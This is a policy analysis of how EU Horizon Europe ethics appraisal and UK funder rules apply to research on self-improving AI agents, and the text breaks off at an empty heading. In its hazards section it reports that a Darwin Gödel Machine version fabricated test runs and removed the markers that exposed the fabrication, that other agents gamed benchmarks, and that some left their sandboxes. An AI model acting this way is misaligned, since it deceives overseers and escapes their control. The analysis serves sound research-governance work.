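# Horizon Europe ethics appraisal and UK responsible innovation requirements: do they reach research on self-improving AI agents?

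## The two funders, self-improving agents and what it means for a rule to reach them

Horizon Europe is the European Union's research and innovation programme for 2021 to 2027. It funds universities, institutes and companies, often in consortia across several countries, for projects that range from basic science to products close to the market. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe the EU’s funding programme for research and innovation* lists among the programme's aims tackling climate change, helping to meet the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and raising the EU's competitiveness. The original budget was €95.5 billion, according to the Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe*. By December 2025 the total was €93.5 billion, according to EUbusiness' *EUR 14 billion for Horizon Europe to boost EU research and innovation* (2025). Most of the money goes out through competitive calls, in which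 the Commission publishes a topic, applicants send in proposals, and outside experts score them.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the United Kingdom's main public funder of research. It began work in 2018 and brings together seven research councils, Innovate UK, which works with businesses, and Research England, which funds English universities. The council closest to AI is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), whose field includes computer science. A British university can come under both funders because the UK joined Horizon Europe as an associated country in 2024.

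Both funders act on researchers mainly through contracts. Their conditions bind only an organisation that has signed a grant agreement containing them, and only for the project the agreement describes, whereas a law on artificial intelligence binds everyone within its territory, whoever pays for the work. A company that trains its next model with its own money is therefore not bound by either funder's conditions. However, a funder can ask for things that no statute requires, and can do so before the work begins, when the applicant still wants the money and has a strong reason to comply.

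### How an agent improves itself

A language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned, and they normally don't change afterwards. A model by itself only produces text, so to make it act, engineers add a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools (a command line, a file editor, perhaps a browser), keeps a memory of what it has done and tells it how to approach a task. The model and scaffold together are called an agent.

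A scaffold is ordinary code, and many agents write code, so an agent can modify its own scaffold. In each round of a loop, the agent reviews records of its past failures, proposes a change, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The change might be a tool that replaces one line of a file where the old tool overwrote the whole file. The copy then runs on a set of tasks, and a scoring program counts how many it solves. If the result is good enough, the loop keeps the copy, which can serve as the starting point for another round. Otherwise the loop discards it. People write the loop and choose the tasks, but no one has to approve each change.

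The same loop can also change the model's weights. The agent chooses data and settings, launches a training run, tests the resulting model and keeps it if it is better. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) points out that in most such systems a fixed optimiser, the standard training algorithm, changes the weights; the agent only decides what goes into it. A programmer can read a change to a scaffold because it is code, but a change to weights alters a large set of numbers, and a reviewer finds out what it did mainly by testing the new model.

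### Three published systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving mathematically that the rewrite would help. Nobody can supply such proofs for real software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started with a simple agent made up of a fixed model (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment), a command line and a file editor. In each of 80 rounds, the program picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, identifies a feature it lacks and builds it. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even when it scores below its parent. Keeping lower-scoring versions helped, since the line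 that led to the best agent dropped in score twice.

After about two weeks, the share of solved tasks had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repair jobs in open-source Python projects. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to guide the search, although the starting agent did about equally well on those tasks and on the full benchmark. So roughly seven points of the gain on the 50 tasks did not appear on the full benchmark, and part of that gap may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also ran a control in which the agent making the changes stayed fixed. Its gains tapered off early, which supports their view that an agent better at coding is also better at rewriting itself.

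As a precaution, they ran every version in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which the agents could not change the host machine, with time limits and limited network access. The archive kept a record of every modification so that a person could trace or reverse it. The paper's ethics statement adds that the work involved no human subjects or personal data and therefore needed no approval from an institutional review board, the North American form of research ethics committee.

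At the University of Bristol, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built a simpler loop, in which the best version so far always does the next rewrite. "Best" means the highest average of a utility U, with cost in dollars and time in seconds:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300))

A run that hits the time limit keeps only half its utility. Half of the formula rewards low cost and speed, so an agent that gave up on every task instantly and at no cost would earn 0.5, the same as one that solved every task just within the time and cost limits.

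Over 15 rounds, at about 7,000 dollars in model fees, the Bristol agent's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. The score fluctuated along the way, with 44%, 27% and 53% in rounds 12, 13 and 14. With 50 tasks, a score near one half has a standard error of about seven points, so the overall rise is much too large to be noise, but the choice between neighbouring versions depends partly on luck. Robeyns and colleagues also warn that their tight time limit probably lowered the starting score and that much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper editing. The loop added little on two benchmarks of mathematical and scientific reasoning, where the underlying model already did well.

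Robeyns and colleagues rely mainly on observability as a safeguard. A web interface shows people each step of the agent's work, and an overseer, a language model that runs alongside the agent, checks every 30 seconds for loops or straying and can cancel a run. The overseer is part of the code that the agent may rewrite. They expect the risks to be higher in a system that also updates its weights, and they call observability alone "clearly inadequate" for such a system.

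Later systems have exceeded both sets of scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites one that scored 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified and 93.3% on Polyglot. That system used a newer model, so it is hard to say how much the scaffold contributed.

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, is the best candidate for the most capable published system of 2026. The survey *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) places it at the capability frontier. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) reports that ELITE, a coding agent from November, went from 60.0% to 85.6% on SWE-bench Pro, but the two systems were given different tests, so they can't be strictly ranked. The case for AIDE² is that its self-improvement loop was applied to an agent that does AI research, which includes training models, designing algorithms and building scaffolds for other agents (Srikanth, Zhao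 and colleagues, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, 2026).

In AIDE², an outer agent proposes rewrites of an inner agent, which then works on research tasks under a fixed budget. The inner agent sees public scores as it works, but the outer loop keeps a rewrite only if the new version does better on hidden data. This makes it harder for the inner agent to optimise for the measure used to select it. In eight days the loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The last accepted version matched or beat Weco's own production agent, the product of two years of human engineering, on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. On a weather-forecasting task it scored 0.793 against 0.404, though the human-built agent's three runs varied widely. The two agents tied on FML-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, with 19.9% against 19.6%.

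How far this counts as *self*-improvement is open to argument. In the main run, Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting and never changed. Robeyns and colleagues do not call an earlier system self-improving for the same reason, since one agent was improving another. Srikanth and colleagues also put an improved agent in charge of the outer loop, in three runs of 50 steps, and it finished level with the human-built one (0.780 against 0.782). On average it came near its final score sooner, after roughly 20 steps against roughly 40, which may be a sign that improvements speed up further improvement. With only three runs on each side, Srikanth and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive, and Wen's (2026) survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, finds no proof yet of reliably accelerating improvement. It also matters that the company ran its own tests. The paper's main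 text has no section on safety, while both of the 2025 papers have one.

All three systems leave the model's weights fixed. Research on models that change their own weights is newer and has less evidence behind it. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let an open model with 27 billion weights edit those weights directly, without training. The best edit raised accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. The newspaper found no independent replication. It also reports that the paper recommends that a person approve every self-made model.

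Agents have gone further in training narrower models. In *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans* (2026), an agent trained eight successive generations of a model that labels satellite images, each learning from the best one before it. The agent then wrote scripts that launched, trained and checked the final generation without further help. The satellite model did not replace the agent that trained it. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reported in June 2026 that no AI system yet built its own successor without significant human involvement.

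### Hazards peculiar to this work

Most software research poses some risk of error or abuse. Four hazards come from the loop itself, or grow with it.

One is drift, where a reviewer approves a description of an agent as it stands at the start, and some weeks later the agent runs on code that nobody on the team wrote. Srikanth and colleagues concede that their improved agents are hard to interpret and that they cannot tell which parts drive performance and which are left over from earlier rounds. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for choosing parents and keeping children stayed fixed, so a reviewer could at least rely on those. Newer designs allow more of the system to be modified. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes a successor in which the component that writes the modifications can also modify itself.

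A version can also game the score by doing well on the measure while failing at the task. Zhang and colleagues found that their model sometimes claimed to have run tests that it had never run, and they set the loop to fix this. The scoring program relied on markers that the agent's code inserted whenever it actually used a tool. If the model's own text imitated the markers, the program counted that as a fabrication. One version earned a perfect score by removing the markers, against explicit instructions, so the program could no longer detect the fabrication that was still there. Zhang and colleagues saw such behaviour more often when the agent could read the checking code.

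AIDE² gives more hopeful evidence on the same point. Its designers asked agents to speed up small programs for graphics chips, and counted a case as gaming if the speed-up mostly vanished, or the program crashed, in real use. The rate fell from 55% to 32% of 38 cases over the run, although nobody had selected for this. The best agent still gamed the measure about a third of the time. It also patched a scoring script that had marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. The patch seems to have been a repair, as Srikanth and colleagues present it, but an agent that can make such a change could presumably also change the script to inflate its score.

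An agent may also act outside its test environment. Both of the 2025 agents had a command line, which lets an agent do whatever the surrounding system permits. A sandbox restricts this, but often leaves some access open. The agents of Zhang and colleagues reached their models through the providers' online services, so their sandbox had to let some traffic through. A score that counts solved tasks does not penalise a version for leaving the sandbox to solve them, as agents under test at commercial laboratories did in 2026.

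The last hazard, release, arises when the project succeeds. Academic teams publish what they make, and both 2025 teams put their code online. A published scaffold may be more capable when others use it than it was in the experiment. When Zhang and colleagues moved their best scaffold from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting scaffold with the same model. Anyone who downloads such a scaffold can pair it with a model that no reviewer considered. Publishing weights is riskier, because a team cannot recall them and users can remove any restraints through further training.

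### Two test projects and four tests

Two invented projects illustrate how the funders compare. In *the scaffold project*, a university agent rewrites its own scaffold around a fixed model, in a sealed container. The project closely resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine and uses no human participants or personal data, so the team can truthfully describe it as involving no people. In *the training project*, an agent with internet access designs and runs the training of its successor, and the team will publish the successor's weights. This goes slightly beyond the published work. The hazards do not apply equally to the two projects.

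| Hazard | The scaffold project | The training project |
|---|---|---|
| Drift from the reviewed design | The code changes every round, but a programmer can read the changes | The successor is a new model, which reviewers can judge mainly by testing it |
| Gaming of the score | Rewrites may exploit the benchmark | The agent may also train the successor to suit the benchmark |
| Action outside the test environment | Needs a flaw in the container | Internet access is part of the design |
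| Release of a more capable system | Arises if the team publishes the scaffold | Planned from the start, and irreversible |

A funder's rule must pass four tests to reach such a project. It may pass all four for one hazard but not for another.

1. *Coverage.* Does the rule apply to the project at all? A rule that starts from human participants, personal data or a list of controlled goods may never begin to apply to an agent editing its own code.
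2. *The question.* Do the forms ask about the hazard? Applicants answer what a form asks. If it asks whether the research involves people, the scaffold project's honest answer is no, and the form has learned nothing about self-modification.
3. *Examination.* Does anyone examine the answer? An applicant's own statement that the risks are low means little until somebody who understands the loop has read it and could disagree.
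4. *Power.* Can the funder change or stop the work? This includes adding a condition before the grant starts, asking for a different design, and suspending or ending a project under way. Timing counts for more than it does in most research. The main AIDE² run took eight days and the Darwin Gödel Machine about two weeks, so a funder that looks at a project once a year could find the whole experiment finished, and its product already public, before the first report arrives.

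## How Horizon Europe appraises the ethics of a proposal

Horizon Europe passes the first test, coverage. Its ethics appraisal applies to every activity the programme funds, in any field, according to the European Commission's *HE Programme Guide* (2025). It is less clear whether anyone in the process would look closely at an agent that rewrites itself. If a university team applied for funding for the scaffold project, its proposal could go through the following stages, though most proposals skip some of them.

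| Stage | Who carries it out | When | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics issues table and self-assessment | The applicant | With the proposal | A list of issues and a plan for handling them |
| Pre-screening (optional) | Outside experts or qualified staff | During the scientific evaluation or soon after | Clearance; ethics screening |
| Ethics screening | Two ethics experts | During the scientific evaluation or soon after | Clearance; conditional clearance, with an adviser, a check or a review; ethics assessment |
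| Ethics assessment | At least four outside experts | Before signature of the grant | Clearance; conditional clearance, with ethics requirements; a request for more information; a second assessment |
| Second assessment (exceptional) | Ethics experts | Before signature of the grant | Clearance, with or without requirements; refusal |
| Checks, reviews and audits | Commission staff or outside experts | After signature | Advice or correction; amendment of the agreement; reduction or termination of the grant |

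### The legal basis

Regulation 2021/695, the law that established Horizon Europe, covers ethics in Articles 18 and 19. According to the European Commission's *The Ethics Appraisal Scheme in Horizon Europe* (2021), Article 18 bars funding for human cloning for reproduction, heritable changes to human genes, and the creation of human embryos solely for research or for stem cells. The programme also may not fund research that every member state prohibits, or work in a member state where it is illegal. None of these exclusions is specific to AI, so the ethics appraisal of research on self-improving agents depends on Article 19.

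Article 19 requires projects to respect ethical principles and EU, national and international law, with particular attention to proportionality, privacy, personal data, physical and mental integrity, non-discrimination, the environment and human health. Most of these protect people whom the research affects directly, and the scaffold project affects no one directly. But applicants must also submit a self-assessment of "all the foreseeable ethics issues" in the project's objective, implementation and likely impact. A team could hardly call gaming of the score unforeseeable, since it has already happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The team might still argue that a flawed score is a scientific problem rather than an ethical one.

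These duties bind researchers through a contract. Article 14 of the model grant agreement requires "the highest ethical standards" and compliance with the applicable law, and Annex 5 adds specific rules. The current text, the European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026), dates from 1 June 2026, when the Commission changed the ethics section of Annex 5 to allow for calls open to dual-use research. The beneficiaries (the organisations that sign the agreement and receive the grant) must pass the same ethics obligations on to their subcontractors and to partners that receive no grant money. The obligations would therefore still apply if the scaffold team hired a company to run the loop.

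### The applicant's form

The ethics issues table asks yes/no questions under nine headings: human embryos and embryonic stem cells; humans; human cells or tissues; personal data; animals; non-EU countries; environment, health and safety; artificial intelligence; and other ethics issues. Potential misuse of results is a concern under all of them. An applicant who answers yes to any question must write an ethics self-assessment. The AI heading was new in Horizon Europe, and the scaffold team would presumably answer yes under it. A British partner would probably add a second yes, since the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) counts countries associated with the programme as non-EU.

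The self-assessment has two parts. The first covers the ethics of the project's objectives, methods and likely impact, and the second covers compliance with ethical principles and the law. The online form allows 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words) for each part, and applicants can put more in an annex. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) asks applicants to describe each issue and how they intend to deal with it, and to supply any authorisations they already hold.

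The scaffold team would have enough room to describe its container, name the person who reads the records of each round and state what would make that person stop the run. Little in the usual advice would prompt it to do so. The University of Ljubljana suggests that its researchers write about informed consent, the selection of participants, data protection, committee approvals and the disposal of hazardous chemicals. This suits most applicants, but a team with no participants, personal data or chemicals could follow the advice fully and write almost nothing.

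### Two experts and what they may decide

Ethics review begins only for proposals that score above the threshold in the scientific evaluation and have a chance of funding. Some are pre-screened first. In 2021 the European Commission described pre-screening as an optional filter for any proposal, in which at least two evaluators use a shortened table that has the headings but not the detailed questions. The 2025 guide mentions it as a way to confirm that a proposal with no apparent ethics issues has none, and allows qualified staff to do it. If the scaffold team ticked no ethics issues, two officials with a list of headings might be the last people to consider the ethics of its project before the grant is signed. But "artificial intelligence" is one of the headings, so they would probably notice the omission.

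At the screening proper, two ethics experts read the proposal. The European Commission instructs them, in a 2022 briefing titled *Ethics in Horizon Europe*, to review the whole proposal, including the planned activities and the work plan, and not only the ethics form. This matters because an applicant may overlook an issue or have a motive to play it down. The experts identify every ethics issue and then decide whether any are serious or complex. How much time they have is uncertain. A practice session in 2022 allowed at most 30 minutes to read a case and prepare an individual report before the group discussion, but real screenings may take longer.

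The experts should clear a proposal that raises no ethics issues or handles all of them properly. If the issues are of medium seriousness and the applicant has dealt with them well, the experts can clear the proposal on condition that the team appoints an ethics adviser, or they can recommend a check or review during the project. If the applicant has dealt with them badly, the experts should send the proposal to assessment. When a self-assessment contains too little information, the experts must first ask whether the activities themselves raise serious or complex issues. If they don't, an adviser or a check is enough and the proposal doesn't need to go to assessment.

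### What counts as serious or complex

The European Commission gave its experts eight general criteria in 2022. An issue is serious or complex if:

- the research could violate fundamental rights and freedoms or undermine EU values;
- it could significantly harm researchers, participants, the public, animals or the environment;
- scientists and ethicists widely debate the ethics of the research area;
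- there are grave doubts that the researchers or their institutions can mitigate the risks effectively;
- the issues arise "at scale", for example because of the number of participants or the use of high-risk technologies;
- several issues compound one another, to the detriment of a particular group;
- there is a high risk of misuse, and nobody can identify or carry out adequate measures against it;
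- the proposal shows a serious lack of awareness of key ethical issues.

Eight areas, one of which is AI and other new technologies, also have more specific indicators. The experts judge each proposal separately, and only research that uses human embryos or embryonic stem cells goes to assessment automatically.

The training project meets several of these criteria on a fair reading. An agent with internet access could harm the public, and once the team publishes the successor's weights, no measure can contain their misuse. The scaffold project is a less clear case. Its sealed container makes significant harm unlikely. Scientists certainly debate the ethics of self-improving AI, but an expert could argue that the debate is about systems far more capable than a university's coding agent. I expect careful readers to disagree about this project, and either decision would be defensible under the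 criteria.

The criterion about lack of awareness could help here. If the scaffold team wrote nothing about drift or gaming of the score, that omission would be a ground for assessment. But the experts would notice the omission only if they knew about these hazards. Their role calls for expertise in ethics, which a person can have without understanding how an agent rewrites its own tools.

### From requirements to trust

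Under Horizon 2020, the programme that preceded Horizon Europe, experts at the screening stage could write ethics requirements for the issues they found, and these became contractual obligations. Under Horizon Europe, screening experts flag the issues, but only the assessment panel can write requirements. The European Commission calls the new system "risk-based & trust-based". Experts concentrate on the serious cases, while the other applicants are responsible for handling their own issues, keeping the relevant documents on file and producing them on request.

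The Commission tells its experts that local, regional and national bodies should deal with an activity that is standard practice and has a clear legal and ethical framework. There is a good argument for this in an established field. A clinical trial already has to satisfy national law and a research ethics committee, and the team must obtain these approvals before the relevant work starts. Requiring the team to send copies to Brussels would add paperwork but little protection.

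The argument is much weaker for a self-improving agent, because there may be no other body to review the project. The scaffold team could say, as Zhang and colleagues did, that it needs no approval from a review board, and its university's ethics committee might never see the project. Under Horizon 2020, two experts could have asked the team to keep a record of every modification, and that request would have become part of the contract. Under Horizon Europe, the experts would have to judge the project serious or complex and send it to a panel, which might not make the request. The 2022 briefing also tells experts to leave specific requirements out of their comments, so they could not make the request there.

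The experts can require an ethics adviser. The beneficiary appoints this person, who must come from outside the organisation, have no conflict of interest and report to the funder. Larger or more difficult projects may need an ethics board with at least three members. Neither the adviser nor the board is responsible for the project's compliance. The experts can also recommend an ethics mentor, usually an experienced colleague who advises without pay and does not report to anyone. A mentor would therefore not give the funder any information about the scaffold team's work.

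The experts set the adviser's mandate, including the issues to follow, the frequency of reports and the date of the first one. In the Commission's example for the experts, an adviser reports once a year and helps protect children who take part in the research. A yearly report would come too late for the scaffold project, but the experts could ask for a first report before the loop starts and name self-modification as the issue to follow. This may be the most useful thing they can do for a project they don't consider serious enough for assessment.

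Applicants can also propose an adviser themselves. According to the European Commission's guidance on these roles, the adviser's mandate then becomes part of the grant agreement. The Commission strongly recommends written reports.

### The assessment, and why refusal is rare

If the experts flag the proposal, a larger panel examines it before anyone signs the grant agreement. This panel has at least five experts according to the Commission's 2021 slides, and at least four, including a rapporteur, according to Fernandez-Ranada's *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (2026). The panel checks the full issues table against the proposal and writes requirements for any issue the applicant has not handled satisfactorily.

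A requirement can change the project itself. The panel may ask the applicant to adjust the methodology, supply further documents, appoint an independent adviser or report regularly to the funder. If the requirement falls due before signature, the applicant normally rewrites the project description that forms part of the contract. If it falls due later, it becomes an "ethics deliverable", a document that the team must submit by a set date. The *Ethics guidance* of the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research under Horizon Europe, allows changes to a project's scope, objectives or methodology in exceptional cases. So a panel could require the scaffold team to keep its scoring program where the agent cannot read it. It could also require the training team to test the successor and submit the results before releasing the weights, or not to release the weights at all.

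Refusal is much harder, because the first assessment cannot end in one. If the panel lacks information that the applicant can easily gather, it asks for it. Fernandez-Ranada explains that the panel sends a proposal to a second assessment only in exceptional cases, when it cannot draw up a list of suitable requirements, and that it can declare the project ethically unacceptable only after that second assessment. The Commission then rejects the proposal, gives its reasons and explains how to appeal. Article 19 requires an ethically unacceptable project to be "rejected or terminated". The procedure makes this finding rare, because the experts must first have failed to think of conditions under which the project could go ahead.

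This seems right for the scaffold project, since a better container, better logs or a hidden test set could plausibly remedy most of its hazards. For the training project, a panel might be tempted to accept remedies that only sound adequate. One can nearly always write a requirement, such as "the team will monitor the agent's use of the internet", but it is much harder to know whether it would work.

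Ethics assessment appears to be the exception. The Programme Guide refers to "the limited number of proposals" that experts flag as serious or complex, and the ERC refers to "a minority of grants". Neither phrase gives a rate or separates AI from medicine or the social sciences, so we cannot tell from them whether experts tend to flag AI projects or have ever refused one.

### What binds the team after signature

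A team whose proposal is cleared without requirements still has obligations. The self-assessment becomes part of the description of the action in Annex 1 of the grant agreement, and beneficiaries must carry out the action as described there. If the scaffold team wrote that its agent would run in a sealed container with no network access, it is contractually bound to run it that way. The team also has obligations under the ethics summary report, which lists the issues the experts found, and under the Commission's guide to the self-assessment.

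Every summary report contains a standard clause, which the University of Ljubljana quotes in full, on ethics issues that emerge during the grant. Under the clause, beneficiaries must address all such issues, including those that nobody identified at the start, and "should inform" the funder of any substantial new ones. Article 19 of the grant agreement (not of the regulation) is worded more strictly. It requires beneficiaries to report immediately any circumstances that affect the decision to award the grant or their compliance with its requirements.

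These clauses suit a project that changes when people decide to change it. A team that adds interviews with children to its plan knows it has done so. In the scaffold project, the agent makes the changes, and the duty might apply differently to each of four events during a run.

1. The agent writes itself a better file editor. The team has nothing to report, because the proposal described exactly this kind of change.
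2. A version raises its score by disabling a check, as happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine. If the self-assessment discussed gaming of the score, the issue is not new, and the team has only to do what it promised. If it did not, the issue is new, and whether it is "substantial" is a matter of judgement.
3. A version opens a connection out of the container. This contradicts what the team wrote about a sealed container, so it affects compliance and the team must report it at once.
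4. The team replaces the fixed model with a newer one. People made this change, and it may increase the agent's abilities more than a whole run of rewrites. The funder can take up to eight months from the submission of a proposal to sign the grant, and longer if there is an assessment, so the model in the proposal may well be out of date on the first day. If Annex 1 names the model, the team is no longer doing what it described. If Annex 1 says only "a large language model", the swap may go unreported.

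So what a team must later report depends heavily on what it wrote in its initial self-assessment. The more precise the self-assessment, the more ways the research can depart from it. This gives applicants some reason to be vague, and only the experts' reading of the proposal discourages that.

The duty also depends on somebody noticing a new issue, and the clause on new issues doesn't by itself oblige the team to read what the agent has written. The team could close that gap by promising in its self-assessment that a person will read every change the loop keeps. This would be feasible, since AIDE² kept only seven rewrites, though understanding the changes would be harder than reading them.

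The problem is worse in the training project, because the self-assessment describes a successor that does not yet exist. Any new issues the successor raises will become visible only when somebody tests it. If the team publishes the weights on the day training ends and reports a problem a week later, it may have complied with the duty to inform, but the report will be of little use. The agreement therefore needs a condition, set beforehand, that separates training from release.

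### Checks and sanctions

The funder can examine a project's ethics without waiting for a report. In an ethics check, the project officer or an ethics officer examines the project internally, with help from outside experts if necessary. An ethics review goes deeper and involves up to five outside experts, who may invite the team to Brussels or visit its premises. Screening or assessment experts can recommend a check or review in advance, and the Commission can start one itself, for example after a warning from the adviser or because of "unexpected new activities". An ethics audit follows a substantial breach of ethical principles, research integrity or the law.

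In a project review under Article 25 of the European Commission's model agreement, the team must provide any information and data the funder requests, beyond the reports already submitted, and give access to its sites. For a self-improving agent, this would presumably include the archive of the agent's versions and the logs of each run. The review's findings can lead to changes in the project description. A check can also take place before the risky part of the work begins. The 2022 briefing gives the example of a project whose use of primates needs review "before the start of the relevant activities". The same wording would fit the first run of a self-improving agent or the release of its successor.

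Sanctions for a breach of the ethics rules mostly concern money:

- *Suspension of payments.* The funder can do this at any moment, in whole or in part, and a suspicion of serious breach is enough. But it must first send a letter and give the beneficiary 30 days to respond.
- *Reduction of the grant.* The funder sets the amount in proportion to the seriousness and duration of the breach, when a beneficiary leaves the project, at the final payment or afterwards.
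- *Termination.* In severe cases the Commission can end the grant.
- *Effects on other grants.* Systemic or recurrent breaches in one EU grant can lead to reductions in others that the same organisation holds under similar conditions.

The last of these probably matters most to a large university, which may hold dozens of EU grants and employ staff to protect them. All four are slow and indirect ways to stop a run in progress. The 30 days allowed for a reply to the first letter could be longer than the whole experiment. A lack of money would not necessarily end the work either, since such a run can cost only a few thousand dollars, which a department could find elsewhere. Reducing or terminating the grant also cannot recall weights that a team has published. The funder does not own the results, and under the Programme Guide, beneficiaries are to disseminate them as soon as feasible. For the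 training project, the funder has the most influence before signature, when a panel can still set conditions on releasing the weights and the applicant still needs approval.

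## The artificial intelligence item in the ethics self-assessment

Artificial intelligence is the only heading in the ethics issues table that the scaffold project certainly falls under, so its ethics appraisal depends heavily on what the Commission asks there. The application form has a single question on AI, and the guide to the self-assessment has a longer checklist that an applicant may never open.

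### One question on the form, five in the guide

On the Horizon Europe form, applicants state whether their activity involves the "development, deployment and/or use of Artificial Intelligence". Those who answer yes must explain in the self-assessment whether this could raise ethical concerns "related to human rights and values", and how they will address them. The wording comes from a copy of the form, the Slovak Academy of Sciences' *Ethics Issues table* (2026).

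Both test projects must answer yes to be truthful. The scaffold team could then explain in two sentences that its agent works only on software inside a container, and that the research involves no people or personal data and so raises no human rights concerns. That explanation would be true and would address nearly everything the form asks, without mentioning that the agent rewrites itself. The word "values" is broad enough to include safety, but nothing else in the question suggests that it does.

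The checklist is in section 8 of the European Commission's guide. It has five questions for Horizon Europe and further ones on weapons for the European Defence Fund. Applicants include the information listed in the second column in their proposal. They submit the documents listed in the third column or keep them on file.

| Question | Information in the proposal | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Does the activity develop, deploy or use AI-based systems? | How participants and users will learn of the system's abilities, limitations, risks and benefits; measures against bias; protection of fundamental rights; ethics risks and their mitigation | Risk assessment and mitigation plan, if relevant; ethics approvals, if relevant |
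| Could the system stigmatise people or discriminate against them? | Measures against bias, discrimination and stigmatisation | None |
| Does it interact with, replace or influence human decision-making? | How humans will keep meaningful control over the most important aspects of the decisions; how the people affected will know of the AI's role | Information sheets and consent forms, if relevant |
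| Could it have negative social or environmental impacts, through intended applications or "plausible alternative uses"? | Why the technology is needed; ethics risks and their mitigation, from research to the period after deployment | In serious or complex cases, an algorithmic impact or human rights assessment |
| Does it raise any other ethical issues? | How the team will address them | Risk assessment and mitigation plan |

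The Commission describes the document as "no more than a 'how to' guide". But the standard clause in every ethics summary report obliges beneficiaries to follow it for each issue that applies to them, so a funded team could not ignore the last four questions.

The checklist also has some influence outside the programme. Dublin City University's *Guiding Questions for Self-Assessment on Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2024) contains five yes/no questions based on it. Such a form may help a local committee learn of AI projects that have no human participants, but the committee will also tend to overlook whatever the Commission's checklist overlooks.

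Version 2.0 of the guide dates from July 2021 and calls the EU's AI Act a proposal "pending adoption", though the Act became law in 2024. The European Society of Endocrinology's *Artificial Intelligence in Horizon Europe proposals* reproduces the outdated passage. Fernandez-Ranada still referred to Version 2.0 in March 2026, as did the University of Ljubljana in April, so the Commission had probably not replaced it by then.

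The outdated legal reference does little harm, since a team must obey the Act wherever it applies, whatever the guide says. The Act largely exempts research, as a later section explains. The outdated examples matter more. In 2021 the Commission had in mind recommendation systems, predictive algorithms and diagnostic tools for disease. All of these produce an output about a person, who may need protection from it. An agent that repairs software and rewrites its own tools doesn't fit that pattern.

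### The principles behind the questions

The Commission took its principles from the ethics guidelines of an independent expert group that it had set up. Four of them bear directly on a self-improving agent:

- *Human agency and oversight.* AI systems must support people in making their own informed decisions, and suitable oversight must prevent adverse effects.
- *Technical robustness and safety.* Systems must be "dependable and resilient to changes", and the applicant must demonstrate this.
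- *Transparency.* The team must document the data and processes behind the system's decisions and be open about its limitations.
- *Accountability.* The people who develop or operate a system must take responsibility for how it works. To do so, they must be able to explain how and why it has particular characteristics.

The other principles are privacy, fairness, and social and environmental well-being.

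Accountability is the most demanding of these for the scaffold project. Srikanth and colleagues found their own improved agents hard to interpret. A university team with the same difficulty could still say how its agent acquired a feature, because the archive would record the round in which the feature appeared. It might not be able to say why the feature is there, except that a version containing it scored well enough to be kept. The Commission doesn't specify how detailed the explanation must be, and an expert could accept an account of how the feature arose as sufficient.

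### Ethics by design

For highly innovative projects, especially in AI, the Commission recommends ethics by design, a method in which developers treat ethical principles as system requirements from the start. *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021), written at the Commission's request, sets out the method. It is voluntary, since the document is not official EU guidance and creates no new obligations. Researchers are to apply it "to a degree matching the type of research", which ranges from basic to near-market. A university team could reasonably claim that its work is near the basic end.

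The method divides development into six phases, each with its own ethical tasks:

1. People specify the system's objectives and ask whether these are acceptable at all.
2. They specify requirements, resources and a plan, with a first assessment of the risks.
3. They design the overall architecture, including logs and means of human oversight.
4. They collect and prepare data, and check them for bias.
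5. They build the working system and document its code.
6. They test whether it meets its ethical requirements as well as its functional ones.

Dainow and Brey allow for repetition, so a loop is not in itself a problem, but they assume a human developer in every phase. In the scaffold project, people carry out the first four phases, then the agent does the building and a program does most of the testing. Following the advice to communicate ethical guidelines to all developers and engineers would, oddly, mean communicating them to the agent, which is the main developer. The team could put the guidelines into the agent's instructions, but the agent might not follow them. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that exposed its fabrications, even though its instructions forbade this.

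Some of the advice works better, such as Dainow and Brey's recommendation that teams treat an ethical failure as seriously as a bug. They consider a system incomplete if it works but fails its ethical requirements. The scaffold team could apply this by discarding any version that disabled its logging or tried to reach the network, regardless of its score. The tests for these behaviours would have to run where the agent cannot read or alter them, or it might learn to game them too.

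Two other recommendations address drift. One is to update the risk assessment at regular points during development, which for this project could mean after every ten rounds. The other, which Dainow and Brey make about training data, is to keep the ability to return to each earlier state of the system. Zhang and colleagues' archive gave them this ability. The method therefore has much to offer, but teams can choose not to use it.

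### What human oversight means here

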